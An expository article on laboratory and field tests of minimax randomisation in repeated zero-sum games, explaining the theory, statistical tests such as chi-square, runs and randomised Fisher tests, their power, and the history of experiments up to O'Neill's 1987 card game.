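# Testing minimax randomisation in repeated two-by-two games: laboratory experiments and observed choice frequencies

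## What minimax predicts about repeated choices

The minimax hypothesis in game theory predicts that, in a repeated game where one player wins whatever the other loses, both players choose at random and independently in each round, with fixed probabilities calculated from the payoffs. Economists and psychologists have tested it in the laboratory since at least 1960. Typically, two people play a game dozens or hundreds of times for small sums of money, and the experimenter compares their choices with the calculated probabilities. Many of these experiments use games with only two actions for each player, the smallest games in which the prediction is not trivial.

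The best-known game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then both show their coins. The first player wins the round if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads, or follows any other pattern, will lose every round once the opponent works it out.

Matching pennies is a constant-sum game because the two players' payoffs add up to the same total however the round ends. If the loser pays the winner a penny, the total is zero, so the game is also zero-sum. The stage game is the single game that the players repeat in every round. A mixed strategy chooses among the actions at random with stated probabilities, such as tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. A pure strategy, such as "always heads", chooses an action without randomising.

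### The minimax argument

The argument for mixing is based on the payoff a player can guarantee. In *An Introduction to Game Theory*, Osborne (2000) describes a pessimistic player who finds the lowest expected payoff each strategy could give against any behaviour by the opponent, then picks the strategy whose lowest payoff is highest. In matching pennies, a pure strategy guarantees no wins, because the opponent may choose the action that beats it. Tossing a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent, even one who knows that the player is tossing.

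The same calculation works for any game with two actions on each side. Let the row player choose between top and bottom and the column player between left and right, and let the entries be the row player's chances of winning the round:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b |
| Bottom | c | d |

The column player wins whenever the row player does not. Matching pennies is the case a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. Entries between 0 and 1 let the model cover games in which the players' choices determine only the probability of winning. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, apply it to the tennis serve. The server picks a side, the receiver guesses which, and each cell holds the server's chance of eventually winning the point.

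Mixing is needed when each player's better action depends on what the other does. For the row player this means a > c and d > b, so that top is better against left and bottom against right. The column player wants the row player's chances to be low, and for him the condition is a > b and d > c. (If all four inequalities point the other way, as they do in the tennis serve, the formulas below are unchanged.)

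Suppose the row player chooses top with probability p. She wins with probability pa + (1 − p)c if the column player goes left, and with probability pb + (1 − p)d if he goes right. As p grows the first expression rises and the second falls. Her worst case is the lower of the two, and it is highest where they are equal:

pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, which gives p = (d − c)/(a − b − c + d).

The column player solves the mirror image of this problem. He wants the higher of her two winning chances to be as low as possible, so he chooses left with the probability q at which top and bottom serve her equally well:

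qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d, which gives q = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

Putting p back into the first equation, or q into the second, yields the same winning chance for the row player:

v = (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d).

So the most she can guarantee herself equals the least he can hold her to. This amount is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two amounts are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This result is called the minimax theorem.

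For a worked example, take a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 0.6. The denominator is 0.9, so p = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, q = 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 and v = 0.42/0.9 = 7/15, or about 0.467. Multiplying the two players' probabilities gives the share of rounds that should end in each cell:

| | Left (4/9) | Right (5/9) |
|---|---|---|
| Top (1/3) | 4/27, or 14.8% | 5/27, or 18.5% |
| Bottom (2/3) | 8/27, or 29.6% | 10/27, or 37.0% |

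The row player should choose top in only one round out of three, even though that row contains her best cell, with its 80 per cent chance of winning. If she chose top half the time, she would win 55 per cent of rounds against left but only 40 per cent against right, and a column player who noticed would choose right every time. A pure strategy guarantees her even less, 20 per cent for top and 30 per cent for bottom.

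However, she needs to mix correctly only because he could exploit her mistakes. As long as he keeps to 4/9, she wins 7/15 of the time whatever she does, even if she plays top in every round. Departing from minimax does not lower her win rate against an opponent who does not exploit mistakes, and the right departure raises it against one who is himself off the minimax mixture.

This reasoning is two centuries older than the theorem. Osborne reports that a M. de Waldegrave applied it to the card game le Her in 1713, while corresponding with the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The two men had already narrowed the game to two sensible rules of play for each side, with payoffs to the first player of 0 and 5 in the top row and 3 and 0 in the bottom row. Waldegrave saw that if the first player chooses the first rule with probability 3/8, he averages 15/8 whatever his opponent does. The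 formulas, which hold for money as well as for winning chances, also give 3/8 and 15/8.

### Minimax and Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Unlike minimax, this definition does not refer to worst-case payoffs. A minimax mixture gives a player the same expected payoff whichever action the opponent takes, whereas an equilibrium mixture gives the opponent the same expected payoff from each of the opponent's actions, since otherwise the opponent would stop mixing. In a constant-sum game the two conditions are equivalent, because the opponent's payoff is the fixed total minus the player's own.

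Osborne proves that the row player's equilibrium payoff equals the highest payoff she can guarantee herself. In equilibrium, the column player best responds to her strategy. Because the game is constant-sum, his best response gives her the lowest payoff that her strategy can bring, so her equilibrium payoff cannot exceed her best guarantee. It cannot be lower either, because she could then gain by switching to a strategy that achieves that guarantee. Her equilibrium strategy therefore achieves the guarantee too.

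When a game is not constant-sum, a player's Nash equilibrium mixture need not be the one that maximises her guaranteed average payoff. Osborne gives an example in which the payoffs, row player first, are (6, 0) and (0, 6) in the top row and (3, 2) and (6, 0) in the bottom row. In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top with probability 1/4 and earns 4 on average. To maximise her guarantee, she would choose top with probability 1/3, which earns the same average of 4 whatever the column player does. Her equilibrium mixture earns only 3.75 against a column player who always chooses left, so a cautious player would have good reason to prefer the guarantee. Some experiments raise only one player's prize, so their games are no longer constant-sum, and the only prediction at issue in those games is the Nash equilibrium.

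### From one round to a whole session

When players have some interest in common, as in the prisoner's dilemma, repeating the game can create equilibria that a single round does not have, because players can reward and punish each other over a long session. Players in a constant-sum game have nothing to cooperate over, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

Over 100 rounds of the worked example, the row player can guarantee himself 46⅔ expected wins by choosing top with probability 1/3 in every round, whatever the column player does. The column player can likewise guarantee himself 53⅓ by playing his minimax mixture. These guarantees add up to 100, so every equilibrium of the session must give exactly these totals. Now suppose that in some equilibrium the row player chooses top with probability 1/2 after two losses in a row. The column player could choose right on those occasions,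 winning 60 per cent of them, and play his minimax mixture in all other rounds. He would then expect more than 53⅓ wins, which no equilibrium allows. The row player must therefore choose top with probability 1/3 after every history that can arise, and by the same argument the column player must keep to his probability of 4/9. Walker and Wooders draw on a similar equilibrium result for tennis, where points matter only as steps towards winning the match. In equilibrium, each player should play each point as if it were the only one, allowing for any direct effect of the score on the chances of winning it.

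Predictions based only on expected winnings ignore attitudes to risk. A player may prefer a sure dollar to an even chance of two dollars or nothing, and an experimenter cannot see how strong that preference is. If the payoffs in Waldegrave's game are dollars, the column player's equilibrium probability for his first rule is 5/8 when the row player cares only about average earnings, but about 0.56 when the row player's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. So if a column player uses his first rule 56% of the time, the experimenter cannot tell whether this contradicts the theory without knowing the row player's attitude to risk.

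Experimenters avoid the problem by giving each round only two outcomes, a fixed prize or nothing. If a player prefers the prize, their expected satisfaction from the round rises with the probability of winning and depends on nothing else, so it doesn't matter how they would value amounts in between.

Wooders and Shachat (2001), in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, proved that in every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with two outcomes per round, the players use an equilibrium of the stage game at each stage, whatever their attitudes to risk. The minimax prediction therefore stays the same even though a session has many possible totals, which might otherwise lead a cautious player to behave differently when ahead. The proof needs only a monotonicity condition on preferences over the session's outcomes, roughly that a player always prefers to win more.

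Working backwards from the last round shows why this is plausible. In the last round, earlier earnings are fixed and only two totals are possible, so each player tries only to win that round, and the chance of winning equals the value of the game whatever happened before. In the round before it, a win adds a prize and does not change the prospects for the last round, so each player again tries only to win that round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

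### Four observable predictions

The theory therefore has four consequences for the record of a session, each of which calls for its own statistical test.

1. Choice frequencies, the shares of rounds in which a player takes each action, should equal the minimax probabilities up to chance variation. In the worked example that is one third for top and four ninths for left.
2. Joint frequencies, the shares of rounds that end in each combination of actions, should equal the products in the second table above.
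3. Win rates should be equal across a player's actions. The row player should win 7/15 of the rounds in which she chose top and 7/15 of those in which she chose bottom, and the column player 8/15 with either of his.
4. Choices should be serially independent, which means that a player's choice does not depend on earlier choices or outcomes, whether the player's own or the opponent's. In matching pennies a player should switch sides in about half of all rounds, after a win as often as after a loss.

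Joint frequencies can reveal departures from minimax that choice frequencies miss. Suppose the column player in the worked example can predict his opponent's choices and always goes right when she goes top. He could still choose left in 4/9 of all rounds by doing so in two thirds of the rounds in which she goes bottom. Both players' choice frequencies would then match minimax exactly. But no rounds would end in the top-left cell, where minimax predicts 14.8 per cent of them, and her overall win rate would fall from 7/15 to 1/3.

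Equal win rates are a less direct sign of minimax play. The row player's win rate with top depends on how often the column player chooses left when she plays top, not on how often she plays top. A gap between her win rates is therefore evidence about *his* play, and about her failure to take advantage of it. However, this prediction can be checked without knowing the payoffs. Walker and Wooders could not compute the minimax mixture for a tennis match because they could not observe the receiver's guess or measure the four winning chances, but they could see where each serve went and who won the point. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, likewise tested equal winning probabilities and serial independence with penalty kicks in football. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and records both players' choices, and so can check all four predictions.

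### Matching averages and random behaviour

The first three predictions concern averages over a session, so a player can satisfy them without randomising. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) use Foster and Young's earlier distinction between convergence in time average, where overall frequencies approach the equilibrium probabilities, and convergence in behaviour, where players come to randomise with those probabilities. They illustrate the difference with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Its average approaches one half, as the equilibrium of matching pennies requires, but an observer can predict the next choice after a few rounds.

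Two players who follow fixed patterns can still match every average that minimax predicts. In matching pennies, suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails, tails while the other repeats heads, tails, heads, tails. Each player shows heads half the time, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and each player wins exactly half the time with either side of the coin. Only the order of their choices shows that they are not randomising. The distinction between matching the averages and randomising became an experimental issue when Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found strong serial correlation in the data from an earlier card-game experiment.

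Theories of learning give a reason to expect the gap. In fictitious play, a standard model, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. Cason and colleagues point out that even when this process leads to a mixed equilibrium, only the average of play over time converges, because each choice is a calculated reply, not a random draw. Later versions add noise to the choice, and in these the players' behaviour itself can converge. But if players also give recent rounds more weight, play may settle near the equilibrium and remain somewhat correlated from round to round. Cason and colleagues also cite market experiments in which sellers' prices matched the equilibrium frequencies on average but moved in persistent cycles. Correlation at the end of a session is therefore not enough to determine whether the players were moving away from equilibrium, had come as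 close as they ever would, or needed more rounds.

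## The statistical tests and what a short session can reveal

The tests of the four predictions all work the same way. The experimenter assumes that the players follow minimax (the null hypothesis), computes a number from the recorded choices, and works out how often minimax players would produce a number at least that extreme by chance. If this probability, the p-value, falls below a threshold, usually 5 per cent, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis. At the 5 per cent threshold, the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis for about one minimax player in twenty. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis for a player who does something else, which depends on how far the player is from minimax and how many rounds the session has.

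### Choice frequencies and joint frequencies

Pearson's chi-square test compares the number of times a player took each action with the number the theory predicts. A player who should take an action with probability p in each of n rounds has an expected count of np for that action and n(1 − p) for the other. The test statistic is

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the sum runs over the actions. For a minimax player in a session that is not very short, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The shape of this distribution depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. Two counts that must add up to n have one degree of freedom, and the experimenter then rejects at the 5 per cent level if X² exceeds 3.84.

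In the card game that Barry O'Neill designed in 1987, a minimax player takes one action with probability 0.4 in each of 105 rounds, so the expected counts are 42 rounds with the action and 63 without it. If the player takes the action 50 times, X² = 64/42 + 64/63 = 2.54 and the p-value is 0.11, so the test does not reject minimax play at the 5% level. At 52 times, X² is 3.97 and the p-value is 0.046, so the test rejects it, but it does not reject for any count from 33 to 51.

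The same formula works for joint frequencies. A two-by-two game has four cells, so there are three degrees of freedom and the critical value is 7.81. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) used both versions of the test on students and professional card players.

Take again the column player in the worked example who foresees his opponent's choices and always goes right when she goes top, but still goes left in 4/9 of all rounds. Over 108 rounds, the joint test would compare these counts:

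| | Expected rounds | Observed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 16 | 0 |
| Top, right | 20 | 36 |
| Bottom, left | 32 | 48 |
| Bottom, right | 40 | 24 |

She chose top 36 times and he chose left 48 times, exactly as minimax predicts, so X² is zero in both individual tests. In the joint test of all four cells, X² is 43.2. A much weaker link between their choices would also lead to rejection. If both players' totals stayed the same, a top-left cell seven rounds below its predicted count would be enough.

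### Equal win rates and the opponent's mixture

To test whether the row player wins at the same rate with top and bottom, the experimenter first computes the player's overall win rate, w. If the two rates are equal, she should have won about a share w of the rounds in which she played each action. Pearson's formula then measures how far four counts (wins and losses with top, wins and losses with bottom) are from their expected values. Walker and Wooders explain that the statistic has one degree of freedom if w comes from the data and would have two if the experimenter knew the true winning probability.

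What this test measures is the opponent's mixture. Let the column player choose left with probability q, independently of her choice, and let q* be his minimax probability. She wins with probability qa + (1 − q)b when she chooses top and qc + (1 − q)d when she chooses bottom. The difference simplifies to

gap in win rates = (a − b − c + d)(q − q*).

The gap between her win rates on top and bottom does not depend on how often she chooses top. In the worked example it is 0.9(q − 4/9), where q is his probability of choosing left. If he chooses left 60 per cent of the time, she wins 56 per cent of her top rounds and 42 per cent of her bottom rounds, whether or not she is following minimax.

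In the laboratory, counting his choices is a better way to find his mistake. Over 108 rounds, 36 of them with top, the win-rate test would detect his 60 per cent in only about 28 per cent of sessions, while the chi-square test on his own choices would detect it in about 90 per cent. The win-rate test has less power because each round's result also depends on the lottery that decides the winner. Levitt and colleagues, who sometimes rolled a die to settle a round, give this as one reason to leave the test out of their main results. They also point out that the test is superfluous once the experimenter has tested the joint frequencies, because equal win rates follow mechanically from them.

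A test of equal win rates may be the only one available in field data, as it was for Walker and Wooders, who could not observe the receiver's guesses. To see how much such a test can show, they simulated tennis matches with invented but realistic payoffs, in which receivers should guess left two thirds of the time. If every receiver guessed left only half the time, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points on one side and 61 per cent on the other. With 40 series of serves, the size of their data set, the test would reject equal win rates with probability 0.58.

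### The order of choices

A test of serial independence should not depend on how often the player took each action. The runs test achieves this by comparing the number of runs with the number that a random shuffle of the same choices would give. Suppose a player took one action n₁ times and the other n₂ times, n in all. In a random shuffle, two neighbouring choices differ with probability 2n₁n₂/[n(n − 1)]. There are n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and the number of runs is one more than the number of switches, so

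mean = 1 + 2n₁n₂/n,

variance = 2n₁n₂(2n₁n₂ − n)/[n²(n − 1)].

The experimenter subtracts the mean from the observed number of runs, divides by the square root of the variance, and rejects serial independence if the result is beyond ±1.96. For 42 choices of one action and 63 of the other, the mean is 51.4 runs and the standard deviation is 4.9, so a sequence with between about 42 and 61 runs passes.

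In short series the exact distribution is safer than this normal approximation, and a counting argument supplies it. If the number of runs r is even, each action has r/2 of them. There are C(n₁ − 1, r/2 − 1) ways to cut n₁ choices into r/2 strings, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from m. The same holds for the other action, and either action can come first. The probability of exactly r runs is therefore

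2 · C(n₁ − 1, r/2 − 1) · C(n₂ − 1, r/2 − 1) / C(n, n₁),

and a similar formula covers odd numbers.

Some predictable patterns pass the runs test. A player who repeats heads, heads, tails, tails for 100 rounds produces 50 runs, close to the average of 51 for a random shuffle of the same choices, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every choice. A player who copies the opponent's previous choice will also usually pass if the opponent chooses at random, because the copied sequence is just as random as the original.

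Regressions can detect both habits. In a logit regression, the logarithm of the odds that a player chooses top in round t is

α + β₁ × own choice in round t − 1 + β₂ × own choice in round t − 2 + γ₁ × opponent's choice in round t − 1 + …,

with each earlier choice coded as 1 for top and 0 for bottom. Under serial independence every coefficient except α is zero. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the equation fits with and without the earlier choices, and has one degree of freedom for each coefficient left out. The repeated pattern of two heads and two tails shows up in β₂, since each choice is the opposite of the choice two rounds before, and the copying habit shows up in γ₁. Brown and Rosenthal found significant dependence on the opponent's past moves among several of O'Neill's players.

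The coefficients also measure how strong a habit is. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) estimated a coefficient of −0.33 on the previous serve for male tennis professionals. A player who uses both sides equally would then serve to the same side again about 46 per cent of the time instead of 50. They gave each series of serves its own constant, because otherwise differences between players' mixtures would look like a tendency to repeat. This correction introduces a small bias in short series, because even independent choices have a correlation of roughly −1/n around their own average in a series of n serves.

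The more tests an experimenter runs, the more likely at least one is to reject by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, a true minimax player fails at least one about 40 per cent of the time. The likelihood-ratio test avoids this by testing all the coefficients at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Ganzfried's *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) applies this correction to a chi-square test of frequencies and a runs test, running each at 2.5 per cent so that a true minimax player fails at least one no more than 5 per cent of the time.

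Ganzfried applied the two tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The tests rejected independent, equal-probability play for 195 of them, mostly because of the runs test. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305, or 61 per cent, were following that strategy, but a failure to reject does not show this, especially after only 50 rounds.

### Power in a session of ordinary length

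A short session can reveal little about one player. If the true probability is 0.4, the observed frequency over 105 rounds has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/105) = 0.048. By the normal approximation, the frequency will lie within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.4, or between about 0.31 and 0.49, in 95 per cent of sessions.

Suppose the player ignores the payoffs and tosses a coin, so the true probability is 0.5. The observed frequency then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.049. The upper limit of 0.494 is only 0.13 standard deviations below that mean, so the frequency exceeds the limit in about 55 per cent of sessions. In the other 45 per cent, the test does not reject minimax play. With 500 rounds, the upper limit falls to 0.443 and the test rejects minimax play over 99 per cent of the time.

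The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with a minimax probability of 0.4 throughout:

| True probability | 50 rounds | 105 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12% | 19% | 31% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 55% | 82% | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 82% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An experimenter would need about 760 rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a player who chooses an action with probability 0.45, and most people would not play that many rounds with full attention.

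Levitt and colleagues programmed a computer to choose each action half the time in a game whose equilibrium is 2/3 and 1/3. Their test rejected minimax for the computer in 65 per cent of cases and failed to detect the departure from minimax in the other 35 per cent. The calculation gives a rejection rate of about 82 per cent for the 75 rounds that each role lasted, but only 13 people faced this program, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

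The runs test has the same weakness. With 42 and 63 choices, a random sequence switches between neighbouring rounds about 48 per cent of the time. A player who switches 56 per cent of the time produces about 59 runs, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The test would reject randomness in little more than a third of such sessions. Over 500 rounds with the two choices in the same proportions, the expected number of runs is 241, with a standard deviation of 10.7. A player with the same switching rate would produce about 280 runs, and the test would reject randomness about 95 per cent of the time.

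An opponent may find these habits as hard to spot during play as the experimenter does in the data. A player who switches 56 per cent of the time is predictable in principle, but an opponent who sees 105 rounds has no more evidence than the experimenter.

### Pooling players

One remedy is to pool the choices of everyone in the same role. Fifty players who each play 105 rounds make 5,250 choices, and the 95 per cent band around 0.4 narrows to between 0.387 and 0.413. If every player chooses the action with probability 0.42, the pooled test rejects 0.4 about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for each individual test.

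But pooling can hide individual errors in opposite directions. Suppose 25 players use 0.3 and the other 25 use 0.5. Their average is 0.4, so the pooled test will almost never reject minimax. Testing each player separately would produce about 28 rejections, compared with the two or three expected if everyone played minimax.

A pooled test can also reject minimax when players have no common bias. It treats all 5,250 choices as independent draws with the same probability, although they come from only 50 people. If the players' own probabilities vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average among the 50 who took part will often differ from 0.4, and the pooled test will reject about 40 per cent of the time. Minimax is still false for those players, because their individual probabilities differ from 0.4.

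Experimenters therefore also test each player separately and ask whether the results together are consistent with minimax. The simplest method is to count rejections. Among 40 minimax players, two on average should fail the test at the 5 per cent level, and five or more will fail less than 5 per cent of the time. Another method adds up the players' chi-square statistics. Under the null hypothesis, the sum of 40 statistics with one degree of freedom each has 40 degrees of freedom, and its critical value at the 5 per cent level is about 55.8.

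The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses more of the information. If every player follows minimax, the individual p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5 per cent of them below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. Let F(x) be the share of the N p-values that are no larger than x. The test statistic is

K = √N × the largest distance between F(x) and x,

and for large N the experimenter rejects at the 5 per cent level if K exceeds about 1.36.

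Too many small p-values count against minimax because the players' frequencies are spread too widely around the prediction, and too many large ones count against it because the frequencies are too close to the prediction. Okano (2014) points out in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment* that if every player matched the equilibrium frequencies exactly, the experimenter would have to reject minimax. People who choose at random usually miss the expected count. A fair coin, for example, lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses only about 8 per cent of the time. Adding up the chi-square statistics would not reveal such a close fit, because perfect matches add nothing to the sum and the usual test rejects only when the sum is large.

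Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, re-examined laboratory data on professional footballers and found that the distribution of their choice frequencies was far from what minimax implies. According to Okano, this was because many of the frequencies were too close to the predicted ones. Switching too often can produce this result. If a player with a target of one half switches 56 per cent of the time, the player's counts vary about 11 per cent less from session to session than those of a random player. The counts of a player who keeps a mental tally and corrects it would vary even less.

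### Discrete counts and the random draw

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes that p-values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the number of runs in a player's choices can take only a few values, and the probabilities of those values differ from player to player. To solve this problem, for a player with r runs, Walker and Wooders draw a number t at random between the probability of fewer than r runs and the probability of r or fewer.

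For example, three heads and one tail can come in four orders. Two of them have two runs (the tail comes first or last) and two have three. If the player has two runs, t is drawn at random from between 0 and 0.5, and if the player has three, from between 0.5 and 1. For a player who randomises, t falls in each interval half the time, so over many such players it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low t means too few runs and a high t too many, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can compare the t values of all players with the even spread. Although a fresh draw gives different t values, Walker and Wooders found that repeating the draws on their tennis data barely changed K.

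For win rates, Walker and Wooders applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test directly to Pearson p-values, without a random draw. These p-values are discrete, so they only approximately follow the uniform distribution that the test assumes. Gauriot and colleagues show that this approximation matters little with 40 series of serves but makes the test invalid with thousands of short series.

They use coin tosses to explain the problem. When many people each toss a fair coin 100 times, 7.96 per cent of them get exactly 50 heads and a p-value of 1. Only 92.04 per cent of the p-values are below 1, whereas nearly all of them would be if they were evenly spread. This gap of 0.0796 does not shrink as more coins are added, but K multiplies it by √N, where N is the number of coins. The product is 0.5 for 40 coins and reaches the critical value of 1.36 at about 290. With enough coins, the test is certain to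 reject, even though every coin is fair.

The sum of Pearson statistics fails for a related reason. In a series of 30 serves with equal winning probabilities, the statistic averages 30/29, slightly above the chi-square mean of 1. The excess is negligible over 40 series, but over 7,000 it adds up to about 241, which is two standard deviations of the sum.

### A randomised version of Fisher's exact test

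Gauriot and colleagues replace the Pearson p-values with a test that is exact for any number of serves. Fisher's exact test takes as given the number of rounds with each action and the total number of wins, and asks how the wins should divide between the actions. With n₁ rounds of the first action, n₂ of the second and s wins in all, the probability that k of the wins came with the first action is

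C(n₁, k) · C(n₂, s − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, s)

if both actions win equally often. The unknown winning probability has dropped out, so there is nothing to estimate.

Take a player who chose top four times and bottom six times and won five rounds. The formula gives the following probabilities:

| Wins with top | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.262 |
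| 2 | 0.476 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 1 |

The ordinary version of the test rejects at the 5 per cent level if the player won none or all four of the top rounds, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true. The randomised version uses the same kind of draw as the runs test. A player with three top wins gets a t drawn between 0.738 and 0.976, and the test rejects if t is at most 0.025 or at least 0.975. This makes the false rejection rate exactly 5 per cent and t exactly evenly spread, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test remains valid for any number of series.

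To compare the methods, Gauriot and colleagues simulated 7,000 series of 30 serves, using the invented payoffs from Walker and Wooders. The table shows how often each method rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level:

| Receivers' true probability of left | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on Fisher draws | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on Pearson p-values | Sum of Pearson statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 85% | 100% | 69% |
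| 2/3 (equilibrium) | 5% | 100% | 65% |
| 0.68 | 66% | 100% | 68% |

In larger data sets, both older methods reject most of the time even when the receivers are in equilibrium. In small data sets, where all three methods are valid, the new test is the most powerful. With 40 series and receivers who choose left 60 per cent of the time, it rejects with probability 0.131, compared with 0.085 for the sum test and 0.055 for the older Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

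The Fisher probabilities used in the new test still hold if the server's choice of side depends on earlier choices. Serial correlation can therefore make a player fail the runs test without distorting the test of win rates.

The drawback is that the same data give a different p-value each time someone runs the test, so Gauriot and colleagues repeat the draws 10,000 times and report how often the p-value falls below 0.05. Longer series narrow the intervals for t, so the draws matter less. They also tried a test without random draws, which adds up the absolute differences between win rates and compares the total with simulated data. With 7,000 series and receivers at 0.65, this test rejected the null hypothesis only about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than by chance.

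### Rejection and distance

Whether a test rejects minimax play depends on the amount of data as well as on how far the players are from minimax. In the simulation with 7,000 series, the test usually rejects minimax play when receivers choose left 65 per cent of the time instead of 66.7 per cent. Servers facing these receivers win 65.4 per cent of points on one side and 64.6 per cent on the other, a difference no player could notice in a match. In a laboratory session of 105 rounds, the chi-square test usually fails to reject minimax play for a player who is five percentage points off. Counts of rejections are therefore comparable only between experiments with similar numbers of rounds and players.

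Some experimenters also report how far each player's choice frequency is from equilibrium. Levitt and colleagues count how many players miss the equilibrium frequency by more than 5, 10 or 15 percentage points. These counts include misses due to chance. In 75 rounds with a target of 2/3, more than a third of true minimax players would miss by over 5 points, and about 7 per cent by over 10.

In *Minimax across a population of games*, Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016) had each pair of players play one of ten games for 500 rounds. The chi-square test of joint frequencies rejected minimax in every game, and for all 90 pairs who knew the payoffs. These results could not show whether minimax describes some games better than others, so Erev and colleagues also measured the distance between observed and predicted frequencies. They calculated it as the square root of the sum of the squared differences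 for the two roles. This distance varied considerably between games.

A small distance is also weak evidence for minimax when a simpler rule predicts nearly the same frequencies. In one of the ten games, the minimax probability of the first action is 0.606 for the row player and 0.454 for the column player. Two players who chose by tossing coins would be only 0.12 away from minimax by this measure. In another game the probabilities are 0.985 and 0.206, and coin-tossers would be 0.57 away.

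## O'Neill's card game and the re-examination of its data

The first laboratory tests of minimax, in the 1960s, found that the theory predicted play poorly. Levitt and colleagues list experiments by Lieberman (1960 and 1962), Brayer (1964) and Messick (1967) among those in which people did not play near the predicted probabilities, and Malcolm and Lieberman (1965) also reported a poor fit. However, some of the experiments from this period gave players little chance or little reason to follow minimax.

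Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson, at Stanford University, came to games from the study of learning. Atkinson and Suppes (1958), in *An Analysis of Two-Person Game Situations in Terms of Statistical Learning Theory*, used a zero-sum game to test whether a theory of individual learning also applied to two people who affect each other's results. The players saw neither the payoffs nor each other's choices. Suppes and Atkinson (1959), in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*, explain that they first thought of the project as a competition between game theory and learning theory. When they designed the experiments, they decided to stay close to procedures in which learning theory had already succeeded. In some of the zero-sum experiments, they did not tell the players that they were interacting with each other.

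In the simplest version of Suppes and Atkinson's theory, a player starts each round attached to one of two responses and makes it. The experimenter then signals which response was correct. If it was the other one, the player switches to it with a fixed probability. Such a player always repeats a winning choice, whereas a minimax player is no more likely to repeat a choice after a win than after a loss. But people who cannot see the payoffs cannot calculate a minimax mixture, so their failure to use it is weak evidence about informed players. Later experiments in the series gave players some information about the payoffs, and Suppes and Atkinson warned that their theory ran into problems as the experiments became more like real games.

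Messick (1967), in *Interdependent decision strategies in zero‐sum games*, used a computer as the opponent. Fourteen people each played 150 rounds against each of three programs. One program played minimax, another chose its best reply to the person's whole record of choices, and the third chose its best reply to only the five most recent choices. People adapted their strategies to each program and did well, though not as well as possible. None of the programs made minimax more profitable than every alternative. A person facing the minimax program could mix the same actions in any proportions and expect the same result, and a person who foresaw the replies of either of the other two programs could beat it.

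Barry O'Neill objected to the payoffs in the early experiments. According to Levitt and colleagues, earlier experimenters had assumed that players cared only about their own money and that their satisfaction rose in proportion to it. If either assumption is false, the experimenter's payoff table does not show what the outcomes are worth to the players, and the mixture calculated from it may be wrong.

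### The 1987 experiment

O'Neill's answer was a game in which every round ends in one of two ways. He recruited 25 pairs of players, and each pair played 105 rounds together without changing opponents. Both players had four cards, an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and in each round they each chose one. The row player won if both chose the Joker or if they chose two different number cards. The column player won if the number cards matched or if only one of the players chose the Joker:

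| Row player's card | Column: Ace | Column: Two | Column: Three | Column: Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | Column wins | Row wins | Row wins | Column wins |
| Two | Row wins | Column wins | Row wins | Column wins |
| Three | Row wins | Row wins | Column wins | Column wins |
| Joker | Column wins | Column wins | Column wins | Row wins |

Walker and Wooders report that the winner of each round received a nickel and the loser nothing, so each pair shared $5.25.

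In each round, either the player or the opponent wins the nickel. Because there are only two outcomes, the players' attitudes to risk do not affect the prediction. The prediction also holds for players who care about the opponent's earnings, as long as they prefer to win the nickel themselves.

O'Neill's card game is four-by-four. To use a two-by-two game, he would have had to either add a lottery or test a mixture of one half. If each of the four cells is a certain win for one side, the only two-by-two game that calls for mixing is matching pennies, possibly with the labels swapped. Its solution is to play each action with probability one half, as people would if they ignored the payoffs and tossed a coin. In O'Neill's game, the minimax probabilities differ from those of a player who picks each card with equal probability.

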